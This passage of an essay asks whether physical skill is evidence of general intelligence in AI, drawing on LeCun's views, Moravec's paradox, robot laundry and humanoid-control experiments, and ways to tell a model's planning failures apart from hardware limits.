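The view that physical skill is evidence of general intelligence is probably closest to LeCun's own. In 2024 he listed "understanding the physical world" among four essential characteristics of human intelligence, and said that "most of human knowledge is actually not language".

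Failure at a physical task counts against a system's understanding only if the system had the means to succeed. A paralysed woman's stillness is no evidence against her understanding, because we know what causes it. She can also show that understanding by, for instance, telling a helper how to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Similarly, someone with a slow arm will drop things, but that is no reason to think she doesn't know cups can break.

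Success at a physical task is also limited evidence of general intelligence. A cat that jumps onto a narrow shelf it has never seen must be good at judging distances and its own strength. LeCun said in 2024 that AI was far from rivalling the intelligence of pets, according to Mint's *This AI pioneer thinks today’s AI is dumber than a cat*, and he may still be right about this sort of judgement. But the jump doesn't show that the cat could plan a journey. Physical skill is evidence of physical understanding, which an animal or a Waymo car can have without many other abilities.

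Some failures do reveal a gap in a language model's understanding. When Claude Opus 4.6 steered Anthropic's robot dog into a trash can, it had detected the can but failed to allow for the dog's width, an error that better legs would not have prevented.

Nilsson's employment test is the clearest case of requiring physical skill for general intelligence, because it covers everything people get paid for. Taken literally, it implies that a paralysed person lacks general intelligence because she can't lay bricks. The obvious fix is to ask what she could do with a working body. Her paralysis then doesn't count against her, and a slow remote arm doesn't count against a bricklayer who knows how to lay bricks. A cat would still fail, because even with hands it couldn't build a wall from a drawing.

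Judging a system by what it could do with a body creates a problem for people who say that language models are AGI. Unlike a paralysed person, a language model can be connected to a robot and tested. Several groups have done this, and the results are mixed at best. An employer may not accept this standard at all. Under an economic definition like the one in OpenAI's charter, a system gets no credit for work it doesn't do, whatever the reason.

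### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to get computers to play draughts or do intelligence tests like an adult, and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so these abilities are highly refined and people use them without effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels difficult because people are bad at it.

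If that is right, how hard something is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine, which is a problem for both sides of the November argument. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued that the proof shows AI has passed the intellectual difficulty of nearly every major field, and that in other areas "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. This assumes that a machine that can do the hardest thing can do easier ones. LeCun argues in the opposite direction, using machines' failure at easy things to cast doubt on their intelligence as a whole. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, makes the more careful claim that AI has overtaken humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". That could be true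 whether or not AI can do physical tasks such as laundry.

The paradox looks as strong as ever for general models. Five days after Alpöge released the proof, Artificial Analysis published the benchmark in which none of nine leading models got any laundry into a simulated washing machine.

The results from trained robots are harder to reconcile with it. Cloth was supposed to be especially difficult, but Sunday's robot now folds it reliably in unfamiliar homes. This suggests that much of the paradox comes instead from a lack of data. The internet is full of written mathematics but has hardly any records of the forces and movements involved in folding a shirt. In Sunday's own experiment, a small share of its pretraining data was enough to fix most of the failures in new conditions.

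If robots mostly lack data, they should improve steadily as companies collect more, but if evolution gave animals something that ordinary training can't easily reproduce, more data will help less. LeCun is closer to the second view. He says that data from cameras and sensors is messier and harder to predict than language, and that it needs a different kind of model as a result. Sunday's result counts against his view for one well-practised chore, but it doesn't show how the robot would do at chores it hasn't practised, where the child in his example is still far ahead.

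### Hands, eyes or understanding

A robot can fail because its model produces the wrong plan, estimates objects' positions incorrectly, or responds too slowly, or because its gripper can't do the task. Researchers can find the cause by removing one difficulty at a time.

The fastest language models that Berman and colleagues tested took roughly 2.6 seconds to respond, about as long as a radio signal takes to travel to the Moon and back. A person on Earth controlling a humanoid on the Moon would also see it fall over. But speed wasn't the only problem, because the models couldn't get a humanoid off the floor even when the simulation waited for them. A person who had to type in a number for every joint would probably fail too, since people don't balance by calculating joint values.

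Claude Mythos Preview still failed 68% of the time with the cursor that measured distances for it. Poor judgement of distance therefore explains a good part of its original failures, but not all of them. Whether bad eyesight is a failure of intelligence depends on the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, include sight in their definition but not motor skill.

SayCan's evaluators graded plans separately from their execution, so they could tell that all the failures with drawers came after the planning.

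The simplest way to check whether a robot's hands and cameras are good enough for a task is to have a person do the task by controlling the robot through those cameras. Companies already do this when they collect demonstrations by teleoperation. If the person succeeds and a model later fails at the same task under the same conditions, the hardware isn't the cause.

The washing machine result would be much more informative if human programmers had tried the same task with the same controls and five practice episodes. If they also got no laundry in, the simulated hand would probably be the cause. In the study by Nvidia and three universities, people did write more reliable robot programs than the models, so the models' own limitations explain at least some of their failures.

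The model could also work through a person's hands. It would watch through a camera and give instructions one movement at a time, which the person would follow literally. A paralysed cook could direct a helper to make a meal in the same way. The hard part would be finding a helper who doesn't quietly correct the model's mistakes.
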